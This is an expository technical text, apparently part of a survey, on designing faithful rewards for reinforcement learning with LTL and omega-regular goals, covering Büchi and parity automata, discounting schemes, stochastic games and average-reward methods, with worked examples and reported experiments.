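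The developers built this environment to mislead an agent that commits too early, so the result is weak evidence of how often the problem occurs elsewhere. Their 2019 paper reported similar effects, again in environments designed for the purpose. In one of these, the agent learned an optimal policy with a slim automaton of 275 states but failed with a limit-deterministic one of seven states under the same training settings. The larger automaton offers fewer options at each step. If success requires ten particular choices in a row, random exploration finds them about once in a thousand attempts with two options per step and about once in a million with four.

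In another of these environments, delaying a commitment helped the agent learn. The goal was for a certain number to eventually stay odd, but the number could switch between even and odd many times while the agent was still acting. A three-state limit-deterministic automaton let the agent commit as soon as it saw an odd number. A four-state version required two odd numbers in a row, and the agent learned reliably only with this version.

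Limit-deterministic automata are still used despite these difficulties. In Hau and Abate's algorithm, the jumps into the accepting part are extra actions that the agent can take like any other. When a simulated run enters a part of the automaton from which success is impossible, such as the trap after a late odd visit, the algorithm stops the simulation and gives the run a value of 0. Jumping too early in a simulation therefore wastes some simulated steps but does not move the real robot.

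## Which rewards make the agent maximise the chance of success?

The agent needs a reward that leads it to an accepting end component of the product. Hahn and colleagues call a reward faithful if every policy that maximises it also maximises the satisfaction probability. The obvious rewards, which are positive for good transitions and negative for bad ones, are not faithful. For Büchi automata, giving each accepting transition in the product a small chance of ending the run in a win produces a faithful reward.

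### A separate reward for each Rabin pair

Sadigh, Kim and colleagues (2014) made the first attempt in *A Learning Based Approach to Control Synthesis of Markov Decision Processes*. They translated an LTL formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton and defined a separate reward for each of its pairs of green and red sets. The reward is positive for green, a large penalty for red and zero elsewhere. The agent learns one policy per pair, and the designer then checks whether any of them succeeds with certainty. Sadigh and colleagues claimed that this procedure finds a policy that succeeds with certainty if one exists, provided that the penalty is large enough and the discount factor is close enough to 1.

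Hahn and colleagues refuted the claim with a grid of four cells. The robot starts in one corner. The other cell in its row has the label $g_0$, the other cell in its column has the label $g_1$, and the opposite corner has the label $b$. The robot can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in its column with probability $1-p$. The goal is to settle in one of the two neighbouring cells and never enter the opposite corner:

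$$(FG\,g_0\vee FG\,g_1)\wedge G\neg b.$$

This is easy. The robot goes once, rests wherever it lands, and succeeds with certainty.

The Rabin automaton has one pair for $g_0$ and one for $g_1$. For the $g_0$ pair, steps in the $g_1$ cell count as red, because $FG\,g_0$ allows only finitely many of them. An agent trained on this pair therefore leaves the $g_1$ cell if it lands there. With probability $1-p$ it returns to the start and can try again, and with probability $p$ it enters the forbidden corner. Its chance $x$ of settling in the $g_0$ cell satisfies

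$$x=p+(1-p)^2x,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^2}=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

The same calculation for the other pair gives $1/(1+p)$. If $p=1/2$, both learned policies succeed with probability 2/3. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, both success probabilities are below 1.

The proof by Sadigh and colleagues relies on a proposition, stated without proof, that a policy succeeds with certainty only if a single pair accounts for all its successful runs. In the grid, some runs of the best policy satisfy one pair and the rest satisfy the other. Their two experiments, with a grid world and a traffic network, each had only one pair, so the problem could not arise. Hahn and colleagues later proved that no reward of this kind is correct for all Rabin conditions.

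### One point for every accepting transition

A Büchi condition has only green transitions, so there is no pair to choose. The simplest reward is then 1 for each accepting transition and 0 for everything else. Hahn and colleagues give an environment with two policies. With probability 0.9, the first takes an accepting transition at every step, and otherwise it takes none. The second is certain to take one at every other step. The second policy is better because it always satisfies the condition, but the first has the higher average reward, 0.9 compared with 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are 90 and about 50. A discount factor closer to 1 does not help, because it raises both totals in nearly the same proportion.

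The mistake is again to reward frequency. The example also refutes the theorem of Sadigh and colleagues for a single pair, because the theorem allows the red set to be empty. Their proof assumes that a good policy would still succeed from any state where a bad policy gets stuck, which is false in this example.

### A small chance of winning

The repair by Hahn and colleagues uses a Büchi automaton that is good for MDPs and a number $z$ between 0 and 1 (they write $\zeta$). They add a winning state to the product. Each time the agent takes an accepting transition, the run ends in the winning state with probability $1-z$ and otherwise continues as before. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the winning state and no other reward.

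With $z=0.99$, each accepting transition gives the run a 1% chance of winning the reward. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions wins it with probability 1, however far apart they are. A run with ten wins it with probability $1-0.99^{10}$, or about 10%. The two policies above now score 0.9 and 1, which is the right order.

For the even-visit requirement, the robot can use the limit-deterministic automaton with states "waiting", "committed" and "trap". Suppose it commits at step 0. The table shows how three routes score at $z=0.99$.

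| Choice in B | Visits to the station | Accepting transitions | Score | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detour once, then direct | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | infinitely many | 1 | 1 |
| always detour | 2, 5, 8, 11, … | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| always direct | 1, 3, 5, 7, … | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot always takes the detour, its visit at step 2 counts as accepting, and its visit at step 5 sends the automaton to the trap. The one accepting visit gives this policy a score of 0.01, even though it never succeeds.

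The score also depends on the automaton's choices. A robot that takes the right route but never commits scores 0, because the automaton has no accepting transitions before the commitment. The robot has to learn the route and the commitment together.

### Why the score is close to the satisfaction probability

Take a positional policy $\sigma$ on the product, and let $N$ be the number of accepting transitions in a run if the lottery never ends it. Write

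- $a_\sigma$ for the probability that $N$ is infinite, which is the policy's probability of meeting the Büchi condition;
- $p_\sigma(z)$ for the probability of reaching the winning state, which is the policy's score;
- $f_\sigma$ for the expected number of accepting transitions on failing runs, with successful runs counted as 0.

The main inequality is

$$a_\sigma\;\le\;p_\sigma(z)\;\le\;a_\sigma+(1-z)\,f_\sigma .$$

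The proof, slightly shortened from the one by Hahn and colleagues, starts from the fact that the lottery can end a run but does not otherwise change where it goes. A run with $k$ accepting transitions avoids winning with probability $z^k$, and a run with infinitely many avoids it with probability 0. Therefore

$$p_\sigma(z)=a_\sigma+\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\Pr(N=k)\,(1-z^k).$$

No term of the sum is negative, which proves the left half. For the right half, note that

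$$1-z^k=(1-z)(1+z+\cdots+z^{k-1})\le k(1-z),$$

so the sum is at most $(1-z)\sum_k k\Pr(N=k)=(1-z)f_\sigma$.

The number $f_\sigma$ is finite because, under a fixed positional policy on a finite product, a run settles in its final end component in finite expected time, and a failing run takes no accepting transitions after that. The score therefore approaches the satisfaction probability as $z$ approaches 1.

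The threshold theorem follows: there is some $z_0<1$ such that for every $z>z_0$, any positional policy with the best score also has the best satisfaction probability. To prove it, we use the fact that a finite product has only finitely many positional policies. If they all have the same satisfaction probability, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, let $a^*$ be the highest satisfaction probability, $\delta$ the gap between $a^*$ and the next highest, and $f_{\max}$ the largest $f_\sigma$. Choose $z$ so close to 1 that $(1-z)f_{\max}<\delta$. Then for an optimal policy $\sigma^*$ and any policy $\sigma$ that is not optimal,

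$$p_\sigma(z)\;\le\;a_\sigma+(1-z)f_{\max}\;<\;a_\sigma+\delta\;\le\;a^*\;\le\;p_{\sigma^*}(z),$$

so $\sigma$ does not have the best score. Because the automaton is good for MDPs, the policy with the best score also maximises the satisfaction probability in the environment itself.

For example, suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.5 and takes no accepting transitions when it fails. Another always takes exactly ten accepting transitions and then fails. Here $\delta=0.5$ and $f_{\max}=10$, so any $z$ above 0.95 is safe. At $z=0.9$, the policy that always fails scores $1-0.9^{10}\approx0.65$, which beats the other policy's 0.5. It is harder to decide how close to 1 to set $z$ when the environment is unknown.

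If some policy succeeds with certainty, every $z$ gives the right answer. That policy scores 1, and any policy with a chance of failing scores less, because each failing run has a positive chance $z^k$ of never winning. The robot and the four-cell grid are both such cases.

A learner may still need a high $z$ to distinguish the policies. Hahn and colleagues tested this in an environment with two chains of states. The misleading chain has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a component without any. The right chain has none until it reaches an accepting component. If the misleading chain has 20 accepting transitions and $z=0.5$, for example, its exact score is 0.999999, while the right chain's is 1. At low $z$, Q-learning gave both chains the same score, so the resulting policy chose between them at random and succeeded with probability 0.5. Above a certain $z$, the policy reliably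 chose the right chain. The estimated score of the misleading chain fell to its true satisfaction probability of 0 only at $z=0.9999$.

### Rewards that arrive earlier

The reward for winning comes late. At $z=0.99$, a robot on the right route needs 100 accepting transitions on average before it wins, which takes about 200 steps. In 2020, Hahn and colleagues derived two other rewards that arrive sooner and rank the policies the same way.

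The total reward keeps the winning state but gives a reward of 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the run ends there. Each accepting transition ends the run in the winning state with probability $1-z$, and a run can end only once. The probability of winning is therefore $1-z$ times the expected number of accepting transitions. Since $1-z$ is the same for every policy, the total reward ranks policies in the same order as their probability of winning.

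The biased discount removes the winning state, so runs never end early. The first accepting transition pays 1, the next $z$, the next $z^2$ and so on. Steps without an accepting transition cause no discount. This has the same expected value as the total reward, because under the total reward a run collects its $(i+1)$th payment only if it has survived $i$ lottery draws, which has probability $z^i$. For both rewards, the expected value is

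$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}z^i\,\Pr(N>i)\;=\;\frac{p_\sigma(z)}{1-z}.$$

In the robot example at $z=0.99$, both rewards give the right policy a value of 100 and "always detour" a value of 1. Every run of the right policy is worth exactly 100 with the biased discount, but with the total reward the runs' values have a standard deviation of 99.5, because some runs end after a few visits and others continue for hundreds.

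### Two discount factors

Standard Q-learning also applies an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ at every step. It moves its estimate for an action towards the reward plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate in the next state. Without this discount, the estimates can converge to wrong values.

Hahn and colleagues show how a value estimate can get stuck too high, using a state with two actions and the reward for winning. One action idles, returning to the same state. The other takes an accepting transition but may lead to a dead end, so the true value of the state is below 3/4. A lucky series of wins can push the estimate for the risky action close to 1. The estimate for idling then rises towards it and can never fall, because each update moves it towards the highest estimate in the same state, which is never lower than its own. With the total reward, such estimates can grow without limit.

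Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem with two discount factors:

| State | Reward | Discount on what follows |
|---|---|---|
| accepting | $1-\gamma_B$ | $\gamma_B$ |
| not accepting | 0 | $\gamma$ |

They prove that the value of every policy approaches its satisfaction probability as $\gamma$ approaches 1, provided that $\gamma_B$ depends on $\gamma$ in such a way that

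$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}\to 0 .$$

The condition means that ordinary steps must cost far less than accepting ones. Suppose that a policy reaches an accepting state again and again, with $n$ other steps in between. Counted from an accepting state, its value is

$$\frac{1-\gamma_B}{1-\gamma_B\gamma^n}.$$

If the condition fails, the agent can again prefer a policy that accepts more often to one that is certain to succeed. In the earlier choice between accepting at every step with probability 0.9 and at every other step with certainty, setting $\gamma=\gamma_B=0.99$ makes the risky policy worth 0.9 and the certain one about 0.50. Bozkurt and colleagues used $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$ in their experiments, which would make the certain policy worth 0.999. A policy that needs 1,000 steps between accepting states would still be worth only about 0.50, so slow tasks need a $\gamma$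 even closer to 1.

The two-discount scheme and the biased discount are the same reward up to a constant factor. Hahn and colleagues show that using the biased discount inside ordinary discounted Q-learning gives the scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues with $\gamma_B=z\gamma$. They interpret $z$ as making the reward faithful and $\gamma$ as only making the learning converge. They add that a single constant discount factor, which other researchers had used, is not strictly correct but usually works well in practice.

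Bozkurt and colleagues tested their scheme on two grid worlds in which a robot sometimes slips sideways. In the larger one, the robot has to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, stay out of a danger zone, and fetch an adult if it wakes the baby. The automaton for this goal has 47 states, and the product has 940. After 100,000 episodes, Q-learning had found a policy that did all of this.

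### The four rewards compared

Hahn and colleagues compared the reward for winning, the total reward, the biased discount and the simple reward of 1 per accepting transition. They ran Q-learning 207,900 times on 11 environments, varying $z$, the learning rate, the amount of exploration, and the number and length of the episodes. The ordinary discount factor was 0.99999 throughout.

They first kept the settings whose estimated value for the start state was within 5% of the highest, which a user could do without knowing the environment. They then used a model checker to calculate the true satisfaction probabilities of the learned policies and kept the settings within 1% of the best. The table gives the shortest training time, in seconds, among the remaining settings for six of the environments.

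| Environment | Product states | Winning | Total | Biased discount | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| risky or certain policy | 8 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.97 |
| 5 × 5 grid | 75 | 1.56 | 7.34 | 0.46 | 20.69 |
| windy grid | 240 | 3.64 | 35.18 | 1.14 | 18.64 |
| windy grid, random wind | 260 | 52.28 | 56.57 | 4.28 | 67.55 |
| large frozen lake | 192 | 0.94 | 8.98 | 2.08 | 25.34 |
| 6 × 6 grid | 352 | 1.17 | 12.77 | 1.70 | 44.58 |

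The reward for winning was faster than the biased discount in seven of the 11 environments and slower in the other four. The largest difference was in the grid with random wind, where the biased discount was 12 times as fast. The simple reward was the slowest in every environment but one.

The biased discount was also easier to tune without a model checker. When Hahn and colleagues took the fastest settings from the first stage alone, the learned policies failed the second stage in two environments with the biased discount, in six with the reward for winning and in seven with the total reward.

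The simple reward never failed this check, but that is not evidence that it works. In the first environment of the table, the policy that maximises the simple reward is the wrong one, and Q-learning found the right policy only because it had not finished learning to maximise its reward.

With the total reward, the problem was that Q-learning overestimated the value of the start state by up to about 3.5 times. Q-learning always uses the highest of several noisy estimates, which pushes values upwards, and the total reward is especially noisy. A discount factor of 0.99999 is so close to 1 that it does little to correct this. Hahn and colleagues suggest that Double Q-learning, a variant that tends to underestimate, might help. They tested only Q-learning, on products with at most 462 states, so the ranking may not carry over to deep reinforcement learning. The times also leave out the search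 for good settings, which took more than 100 days of processor time.

### What has changed in discounting

Many papers set $\gamma$ to exactly 1, so that only accepting states cause a discount. *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can give wrong values even for a fixed policy. In the Bellman equation, a state's value is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. In the robot's trap, there is no reward or discount, so the equation only sets the trap's value equal to itself, and any number solves it. Xuan and colleagues restore a unique solution by requiring the value 0 in every component that the run never leaves and that has no accepting states. *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) examines whether applying the equation repeatedly still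 leads to the right values when $\gamma=1$.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) presents a method, first published in 2023, in which the reward grows during a run. The product includes a counter of accepting visits, up to some maximum. After $n$ such visits, the next one gives a reward of $R_n$ and discounts everything that follows by $1-R_n$. This is equivalent to winning with probability $R_n$ at that visit, so the method generalises the lottery by letting the odds vary with $n$.

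Small early rewards give the agent less reason to choose a path that visits accepting states a few times and then fails. Suppose a path has ten accepting visits and then a dead end. If each visit gives a reward of 0.1, the path is worth 0.65. If each of the first ten visits gives 0.001, the path is worth only 0.01, and later visits on other paths can still earn more. Shao also gives explicit bounds for choosing the rewards and $\gamma$.

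Other researchers have dropped discounting altogether. Kazemi and colleagues, for example, learn omega-regular goals from average reward in a single endless run.

### What has changed in reward sparsity

All the faithful rewards above are zero until the first accepting transition, which an agent that explores at random may take a long time to find. One remedy is to learn more from each step. The designer knows the automaton, so the learner can calculate what would have happened if the automaton had been in a different state. In the robot example, one real move from B to A gives experience for all five automaton states. The learner finds that the direct route leads to the trap from (B, even, committed) and to an accepting transition from (B, odd, committed). *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (2023) uses this method, and so does Shao. The reward stays the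 same, so it remains faithful.

*Do It for HER* (2026) combines this method with hindsight experience replay, which treats the outcome of a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. With $|Q|$ automaton states, each attempt produces $2|Q|$ artificial attempts. Its automata read finite traces, so the results do not directly cover goals such as the even-visit requirement.

Bozkurt, Belta and Lin (2025), in *Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation*, keep the two-discount reward but make it smooth. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s must stop in a parking area between 10 and 20 metres ahead. It succeeds if it brakes at any constant rate between 2.5 and 5 m/s². As a function of the braking rate, the ordinary reward is nearly flat, with sudden jumps at these two limits, so it gives the learner little information about whether to brake harder or more gently.

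In the smooth version, each label that used to hold when some signal $g(s)$ was positive now holds with probability $1/(1+e^{-g(s)})$. The automaton is then in each state with some probability, and the reward is $(1-\gamma_B)$ times the probability of being in an accepting state. If the simulator is also differentiable, the learner can calculate how a small change in its actions would change the reward.

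In one test, a cart had to swing a pole through two target heights while staying within limits on its speed and position. The automaton had three states with 64 transitions each, and only one transition gave a reward. With the smooth reward, gradient-based methods reached an estimated satisfaction probability above 0.8 within 20 million steps. SAC and PPO, two standard deep-learning algorithms that do not use the simulator's gradients, did worse. After 100 million steps, SAC had learned nothing useful in any of five runs, and PPO had failed in one of five. The smoothing was essential to the gain, since the gradient-based methods performed much worse when Bozkurt and colleagues gave them the ordinary reward.

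Smoothing can make the reward unfaithful. Suppose the goal is to see a label infinitely often, and the label never holds but has a smoothed probability of 1% at every step. With $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, an endless run has a value of 0.91, although its satisfaction probability is 0. Bozkurt and colleagues state an error bound that would limit the difference to 0.5 here, but their proof discounts non-accepting steps by $\gamma_B$ instead of $\gamma$. They do note that the probabilities must be exactly 0 or 1 when the signal is far enough from its threshold, and they rely on numerical rounding to ensure this.

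## Can rewards come from parity automata or long-run averages?

Rewards can come from either, under certain conditions. The faithful rewards in the previous section need a Büchi automaton, and for the even-visit requirement this means the agent must decide when to commit. With a parity automaton, the agent does not have to make that decision. A lottery whose odds depend on the priority turns the parity automaton directly into a reward, which works even when the agent faces an opponent. Average reward works for every omega-regular goal if the reward has enough memory, and for some goals it lets the agent learn in a single endless run.

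### A lottery with two exits

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, add two final states to the product, one for winning and one for losing. If $d$ is the largest priority, each step with priority $i$ ends the run with probability

$$\varepsilon^{\,d+1-i},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number between 0 and 1. The run ends in the winning state if $i$ is even and in the losing state if $i$ is odd. Otherwise it continues as before. The agent gets a reward of 1 for winning and nothing else. (In their paper, odd priorities win.)

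For the even-visit automaton, $d=3$ and the lottery looks like this:

| Step | Priority | Chance of ending the run | With $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visit at an odd step | 3 | $\varepsilon$ | 1 in 10 | loss |
| visit at an even step | 2 | $\varepsilon^2$ | 1 in 100 | win |
| no visit | 1 | $\varepsilon^3$ | 1 in 1,000 | loss |

Take the robot that starts in B and reaches the station A either directly or by a detour. If it takes the detour once and then always goes direct, every visit is at an even step, and its probability of winning is

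$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon^3)^2}{1+\varepsilon-\varepsilon^3}.$$

The table compares this policy with two others.

| Choice in B | Recurring priorities | Score, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Score, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| detour once, then direct | 1, 2 | 0.908 | 0.990 | 1 |
| always detour | 1, 2, 3 | 0.089 | 0.010 | 0 |
| always direct | 1, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that always takes the detour makes as many even visits as odd ones, but each odd visit is $1/\varepsilon$ times as likely to end the run. More generally, let $f_i$ be the long-run share of steps with priority $i$. For small $\varepsilon$, the odds of winning are roughly

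$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{even}} f_i\,\varepsilon^{\,d+1-i}}{\sum_{i\ \text{odd}} f_i\,\varepsilon^{\,d+1-i}}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the term for the largest recurring priority outweighs all the others because it has the smallest exponent. The odds therefore go to infinity if that priority is even and to zero if it is odd. To prove this, Hahn and colleagues compute the expected number of visits to each state before the run ends. The ratios between these numbers approach positive constants, so only the powers of $\varepsilon$ matter in the limit.

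A run may also end before the agent reaches its final end component. The probability of this is at most $\varepsilon$ times the expected number of steps the agent needs to get there, so it also goes to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. Therefore, as with the Büchi lottery, the policy with the best score also has the best satisfaction probability if $\varepsilon$ is below some threshold.

The threshold depends on how rare the bad events are. Suppose a robot makes one odd visit for every 999 even ones. It fails the requirement but still wins about 90% of the time at $\varepsilon=0.01$, compared with about 9% at $\varepsilon=0.0001$.

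Runs are long when $\varepsilon$ is small. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the right policy takes about 20,000 steps on average to reach one of the two exits, compared with about 200 under the Büchi lottery at $z=0.99$.

### Playing against an opponent

In a stochastic parity game, two players share an MDP, and each chooses the action in some of the states. One tries to maximise the probability that the parity condition holds, and the other tries to minimise it. The value of the game is this probability when both play optimally. Hahn and colleagues prove that the value of the lottery game approaches the value of the parity game as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0. For small enough $\varepsilon$, each player's optimal policies in the lottery game are also optimal in the parity game.

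The argument for MDPs carries over to two-player games because both players have optimal positional policies. Once both players fix such a policy, the game becomes a Markov chain, and the calculation above applies. Stalling does not help the opponent either, because every step has some chance of ending the run.

Good-for-MDPs Büchi automata do not have this guarantee. Suppose an opponent can delay the robot by one step, but only once, and so cause a single odd visit. The robot can always correct its timing afterwards, so it can meet the even-visit requirement with certainty. With the limit-deterministic automaton, however, the opponent waits until the robot has committed and then delays it, which sends the automaton to its trap. The robot also fails if it never commits. The parity automaton requires no such commitment, and a single step with priority 3 gives the robot only a chance $\varepsilon$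 of losing.

Hahn and colleagues tested the lottery on 14 games with minimax Q-learning, which uses the highest estimate in the agent's states and the lowest in the opponent's. Several were pursuit games in which a cop chases a robber around a house-shaped graph, with the two taking turns to move. The cop can always win if the robber must move on every turn, but the robber can always escape if allowed to stand still. If each move succeeds only half the time, the cop wins with probability 1 even when the robber may stand still. The learner got all of these right within about four seconds. The researchers checked the cop's learned policies by fixing them and solving the rest of the game exactly with Mungojerrie.

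In 13 of the 14 games, the learned policy came within 0.01 of the best possible value. The exception was a game with two robots and 45,784 states. It needed $\varepsilon=0.003$ and 17 minutes of training, and the learned policy succeeded with probability 0.94 instead of 1. Two games had three priorities and the rest had two, so these results are weak evidence about conditions with many priorities.

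*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks* (2021) also uses a deterministic parity automaton to learn against a worst-case environment. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes a discounted version that gives a reward of 1 in states with even priority and 0 elsewhere, with a separate discount factor for each priority. As these factors approach 1 one after another, the value of the discounted game approaches the value of the parity game.

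Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for stochastic parity games, even with known transition probabilities. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (2026) shows that planning for an agent with uncertain transition probabilities is at least as hard, because planning for the worst case is like playing against an opponent.

### A shorter lottery for a single agent

Without an opponent, Hahn and colleagues can avoid the powers of $\varepsilon$ by adding a small device, the priority tracker, which starts inactive and switches on with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. It pairs each even priority with the odd one below it and, once on, records the highest pair seen so far. Whenever the even priority of that pair occurs, the run ends in a win with probability $\varepsilon$.

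For the even-visit requirement, each even visit after the tracker becomes active has a chance $\varepsilon$ of winning, and a single odd visit permanently rules out winning. The tracker thus makes the limit-deterministic automaton's commitment at a random time, so the agent doesn't have to make that decision. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the right policy wins after about 300 steps instead of 20,000.

The delaying opponent defeats this method as well. It watches the tracker, waits until it wakes and then causes one odd visit.

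The table shows how long Q-learning took, in seconds, on five MDPs.

| Environment | Limit-deterministic Büchi automaton | Two exits | Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| deferred | 3.63 | 2.73 | 0.52 |
| traffic network | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| chocolates | 1,523.89 | 13.21 | 8.14 |
| shoot | 0.36 | over 2,000 | 33.26 |
| grid with six priorities | 25.59 | 58.26 | 13.97 |

In "deferred" and "chocolates", an agent with a Büchi automaton has to learn to postpone its commitment, while an agent using the parity methods has no such choice to make. In "shoot", the parity methods found a good policy fairly easily, but the comparison required estimating the policy's satisfaction probability to within 10%, and that took a very small $\varepsilon$.

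### Why Rabin automata cannot work the same way

A similar reward for Rabin automata would be useful because they can be smaller than parity automata. Hahn and colleagues proved in 2022 that no such reward exists in general if it depends only on the automaton's transitions and a few parameters, such as $\varepsilon$, that may be tuned to the environment.

A set of automaton states is *recurring* if some trace makes the automaton visit exactly these states infinitely often. It is accepting if such a trace meets the acceptance condition, and rejecting otherwise. The theorem covers any reward that ranks policies in the same order as their satisfaction probabilities, up to an arbitrarily small error. It also assumes that the way of adding up rewards is *convex*, meaning that if two memoryless policies are optimal, so is a policy that tosses a coin between them at every step. Discounted reward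 and the probability of reaching a winning state are both convex.

Under these assumptions, any recurring union of accepting sets must be accepting, and any recurring union of rejecting sets must be rejecting. Here is an outline of the proof.

1. Take an environment in which the agent can choose the next label set freely, and two accepting sets $E_1$ and $E_2$ whose union is recurring.
2. For each set there is a memoryless policy on the product that ends up visiting exactly that set forever. Both policies succeed with certainty, so both must earn the highest reward.
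3. By convexity, a policy that tosses a coin between them also earns the highest reward, so it must succeed with certainty too.
4. With probability 1, this mixed policy visits every state in $E_1\cup E_2$ infinitely often. The union is therefore accepting.

For rejecting sets, the same argument applies to the policies with the lowest reward.

Parity passes the test, because the largest priority in a union always comes from one of the sets. The other conditions compare as follows.

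| Condition | Unions of accepting sets accept | Unions of rejecting sets reject |
|---|---|---|
| Büchi, co-Büchi, parity | yes | yes |
| Rabin | not always | yes |
| Streett | yes | not always |

For the Rabin condition, take the language "eventually only $a$, or eventually only $b$" and the two-state automaton for the lamp that must eventually stay on or stay off. Each state alone is an accepting set, but the set of both states is rejecting. "Always choose $a$" and "always choose $b$" both succeed with certainty, but a policy that chooses between $a$ and $b$ by coin toss at each step keeps switching forever and fails. A reward that scores the first two policies correctly must give the coin-toss policy the same score.

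The theorem applies only to this particular automaton. An automaton for the same language with a third state can use a parity condition, which does have a correct reward. The theorem also explains why choosing better reward values could not repair the 2014 attempt to reward each Rabin pair.

Average reward is not convex, although Hahn and colleagues also list it as convex. Suppose a robot in one of two rooms earns 1 when it stays and 0 when it changes rooms. The policies "stay in room 1, leave room 2" and "stay in room 2, leave room 1" both average 1 from any starting point, but tossing a coin between them at every step averages 0.5. The proof therefore does not cover average reward.

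Simply averaging rewards from the lamp automaton fails anyway. Suppose the agent can choose between three policies:

- with probability 0.9 the lamp never changes, and is equally likely to be on or off, and otherwise it switches at every step;
- the lamp switches every 50 steps;
- the lamp switches at every step.

Each policy's average reward is a weighted mean of the rewards for leaving the lamp alone and for switching it. The weights on leaving it alone are 0.9, 0.98 and 0. Only the first policy ever succeeds, but its weight lies between the other two, so no choice of rewards can make it the single best.

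### Average reward with more memory

A reward that depends on more of the history can solve this problem. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues translate every omega-regular goal into an average reward. They use a reward machine, a finite-state device that reads each transition of the environment, updates its state and outputs a reward that may depend on that state.

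The machine must track the automaton's state to distinguish a car that has visited the petrol station once from one that never has. It must also record whether the agent has kept to a plan. Suppose a robot must visit the station infinitely often, and at home it can either wait or make a trip there. Home and station together form an accepting end component. If every step inside the component earned 1, a robot that waited at home forever would have the highest average. If only visits earned 1, the reward would again favour visiting more often over being more certain to visit infinitely often.

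Le and colleagues therefore select a smaller accepting component with exactly one allowed action in each state. In the example, the allowed action at home is to leave. The agent earns 1 per step while it follows the allowed actions, and nothing after its first departure from them. Each run then has an average of either 1 or 0, however rarely it visits the station. A policy's average reward is the probability of a run with average 1, and such a run meets the goal with probability 1. Some satisfying policies have an average reward of 0, such as one that waits once at home before each trip, but for at least one optimal policy, the average reward equals the probability of meeting the goal.

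If the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities, this machine is about as large as the automaton. Otherwise, the designer cannot identify the accepting components in advance, so the machine must also record which transitions have occurred. It bases rewards on the components in the part of the product discovered so far. When a new transition appears, it updates those components and lets the agent try again.

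Suppose a robot keeps using a shortcut on which it sometimes falls into a stairwell. Until the first fall, the shortcut seems to belong to an accepting component, and the robot earns 1 per step. With probability 1 the robot eventually falls, and its average reward then tends to 0.

The machine is finite but can be exponentially large. The product for the robot with A, B and C has six states and at most two actions in each, which allows 72 possible transitions and $2^{72}$ sets of them, about 4.7 sextillion. Only eight of those transitions actually exist, so a run meets at most eight, and a learner does not have to store the full table. The machine must also read the environment's states. Alur and colleagues had already shown that a reward machine that reads only the labels cannot achieve this for all LTL goals.

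To learn from average reward, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round $k$, a standard algorithm looks for a policy with

- discount factor $1-1/k$,
- an error of at most $1/k$ in the discounted reward,
- a probability of at most $1/k^2$ that it misses this accuracy.

If the average rewards of two policies differ by $g$, their discounted rewards differ by roughly $gk$ for large $k$. This gap grows while the permitted error shrinks, so eventually every successful round returns a policy with the best average. The failure probabilities sum to at most $\pi^2/6$, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. From some round on, every returned policy is therefore optimal, although the learner cannot tell when it has reached that round.

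### Learning in a single endless run

Most of these algorithms restart the environment, so they can't be used for a robot that cannot be put back at its starting point. Kazemi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns from average reward without restarts, but only for restricted classes of environments and goals.

The environment must be *communicating*, which means that from every state the agent can reach every other state under some policy. The robot with A, B and C satisfies this, but the four-room building does not because the robot can never leave the stairwell.

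The goal must be an *absolute liveness* property, meaning that at least one trace satisfies it and that adding any finite prefix to a satisfying trace gives another satisfying trace. "Visit the station infinitely often" and "stay at home from some point on" qualify. "Never enter the stairwell" does not, because adding a prefix that enters the stairwell violates it.

The even-visit requirement does not qualify either. The trace $(\{p\}\,\emptyset)^\omega$ meets it, but adding one blank step in front moves every visit to an odd step. The requirement does satisfy Alpern and Schneider's liveness property, which is a weaker restriction than the one it fails here.

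In the product of the environment and the automaton, the agent can get stuck in one part of the automaton even if it can reach every state of the environment. Kazemi and colleagues therefore let it reset the automaton to its start state at any time. A reset leaves the environment unchanged and gives a negative reward $c$. Accepting transitions give a reward of 1, and all other steps give 0.

For an absolute liveness goal, a finite number of resets is harmless, because a run that meets the goal after the last reset also meets it as a whole. But with the even-visit requirement, a robot could take the direct route every time, reset the automaton once at an odd step, and have all its later odd visits counted as even. The single penalty does not affect the long-run average, so the robot's average reward is as high as that of a robot that follows the requirement.

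Making the clock part of the environment fixes this. Split each of the states A, B and C into an even and an odd copy, and label the even ones *clock*. The requirement becomes $GF(\mathit{clock}\wedge p)\wedge FG(p\to\mathit{clock})$. Whether a run satisfies this formula doesn't depend on any finite prefix, and resetting the automaton no longer changes the clock. The six-state environment is still communicating, because the detour lets the robot switch between even and odd, so the method applies.

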